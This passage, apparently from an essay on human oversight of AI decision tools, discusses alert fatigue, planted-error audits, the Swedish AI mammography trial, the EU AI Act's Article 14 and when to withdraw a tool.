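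Boston Medical Center tested something similar with its heart monitors. Whalen and colleagues (2014), in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*, reported that changing the default settings cut audible alarms by 89 per cent. This before-and-after study covered one hospital, so it shows that managers can greatly reduce alarm noise, but not that every hospital can do so safely.

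The case for **paid time for checking** is mostly indirect. People in the 1993 flight simulation caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only job, but no workplace trial seems to have tested what happens when an employer adds time for checking. A manager can at least calculate the time needed before issuing a mandate. At ten minutes a visit, 114 alerts need 19 hours of nursing and 53 alerts need about nine. If the hospital will not pay for either, requiring an answer to every alert will mainly lead nurses to click a response without visiting the patient.

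**Audits with known errors.** An employer can plant errors in a tool's output and count how many of them staff find. Some laboratory evidence suggests that this may also train staff to catch errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, had people look for rare weapons in simulated baggage X-rays. Short bursts of practice with many weapons and full feedback helped them miss fewer when weapons became rare again.

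An audit should include correct output as well as planted errors, to show how often people change what was right. Small audits are imprecise. If a caseworker finds seven of ten planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 35 to 93 per cent, so managers should use the results to judge the process, not her. Someone has to remove the planted errors before a decision reaches a family.

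A form that asks staff for a reason only when they reject an AI recommendation may push them to accept bad ones. A similar one-sided requirement changed how US doctors prescribed. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) required some doctors to type a justification into the patient's record whenever they prescribed an antibiotic that guidelines advised against. The aim was to reduce inappropriate prescribing, which fell by about seven percentage points more than among doctors without the requirement. Requiring a reason for every acceptance of AI advice as well would double the typing, so an employer might instead ask for one in a random tenth of all decisions, whether staff accepted or rejected the advice. Nobody seems to have tested this suggestion on AI advice.

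Somebody has to read the overrides, decide whether the tool or the person was wrong, fix what needs fixing and tell the person who reported it. If Agnes is right that the software underrates surgical patients, the hospital could confirm this from its records and change the score or set a separate threshold. She could then stop visiting all of them. If she is wrong, she could stop sooner. This process is the most direct way for the organisation to use what staff find through hidden checking, but most of the evidence for it comes from places that lacked it, such as the child-welfare hotline, where staff gave up sending comments.

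### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence for a planned change comes from a randomised trial in Sweden that introduced AI software and reorganised the work around it. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. Of the about 106,000 women in the trial, half had this standard reading. For the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

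Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for standard reading, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. ecancer reported the same month that interim results had shown reading workload falling by 44 per cent.

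The saving comes almost entirely from how the work is divided. Under standard reading, 100 mammograms need 200 readings. If about ten get the top score and are read twice, while the other 90 are read once, the new scheme needs 110 readings, which is 45 per cent fewer.

The experiment with planted errors in mammogram ratings showed that radiologists can follow bad AI advice. The Swedish trial doesn't contradict this. It found that the whole arrangement detected more cancers, but it did not measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong mark or a falsely low score. Such mistakes must have been rare enough, or the gains elsewhere large enough, for women to benefit overall.

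The researchers compared the software's performance when its intended users worked with it to that of the existing service, and they decided in advance which second readings to drop. These two features seem to matter most. If a clinic had bought the same software and told its radiologists to "use AI" while still requiring two readings, careful radiologists would have had three opinions to reconcile. Hurried ones would have decided for themselves when to treat the second reading as a formality, and the clinic would have had no record of either practice.

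Other employers can copy this only to a limited extent. The trial used one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would never have caused harm. A screening service also eventually learns about many of the cancers it missed, whereas a welfare office may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim.

### Can the law require effective oversight?

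Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on output, which the article calls automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

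Awareness is the weakest item on this list. Students in the flying task knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Authority and support could do more, if regulators interpret them to include time to check and protection for reasonable overrides. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, so at least the second person doesn't check it already knowing the first person's answer. However, Article 14 is about preventing harm. It sets no target for how many errors overseers should catch and does not require anyone to reduce needless checking.

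Most of these duties also do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and decisions on welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. The policies then do harm as well as failing to help, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

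Oversight can be seen as a skill and a working arrangement, and employers can test and improve both. Hotline staff corrected many faulty scores when they could see the underlying records. People accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had the source paragraphs than when they had an AI's explanation. These results suggest that some arrangements work, even though others have failed.

But this reply only helps an organisation that has done the testing. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works, subject to public review. That is compatible with the reply and leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about what to do when the evidence is missing. Green has the better case there, because if nobody has measured how many errors caseworkers catch, saying that "a human makes the decision" gives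 a claimant little protection.

### Withdrawing the tool

Sometimes no remedy is good enough. In the earlier example of AI-written case summaries, writing one by hand cost the employer an average of 7.4 minutes, including the later cost of mistakes. With software that got one in ten wrong and a three-minute check, the cost was:

3 + 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 240 minutes

where *d* is the share of errors that the check catches. The software breaks even only if *d* is about 82 per cent, and the better of the two caseworkers caught 60. An employer could try source passages, audits and more time. If the catch rate stayed well below 82 per cent, it should let people write by hand again until the software improved.

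Managers can withdraw a tool more easily if they set the conditions for doing so before launch, when nobody yet has to defend the purchase. They also need to count what staff would lose without it. If the ward's software finds four patients a month whom no nurse had noticed, switching it off could harm such patients, however irritating the other alerts are. The hospital could instead keep the software and raise the alert threshold.

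The hospital could also make the tool optional. It would need another way to reach any patients whom only the software had flagged, but managers could then see which nurses chose to keep it on.
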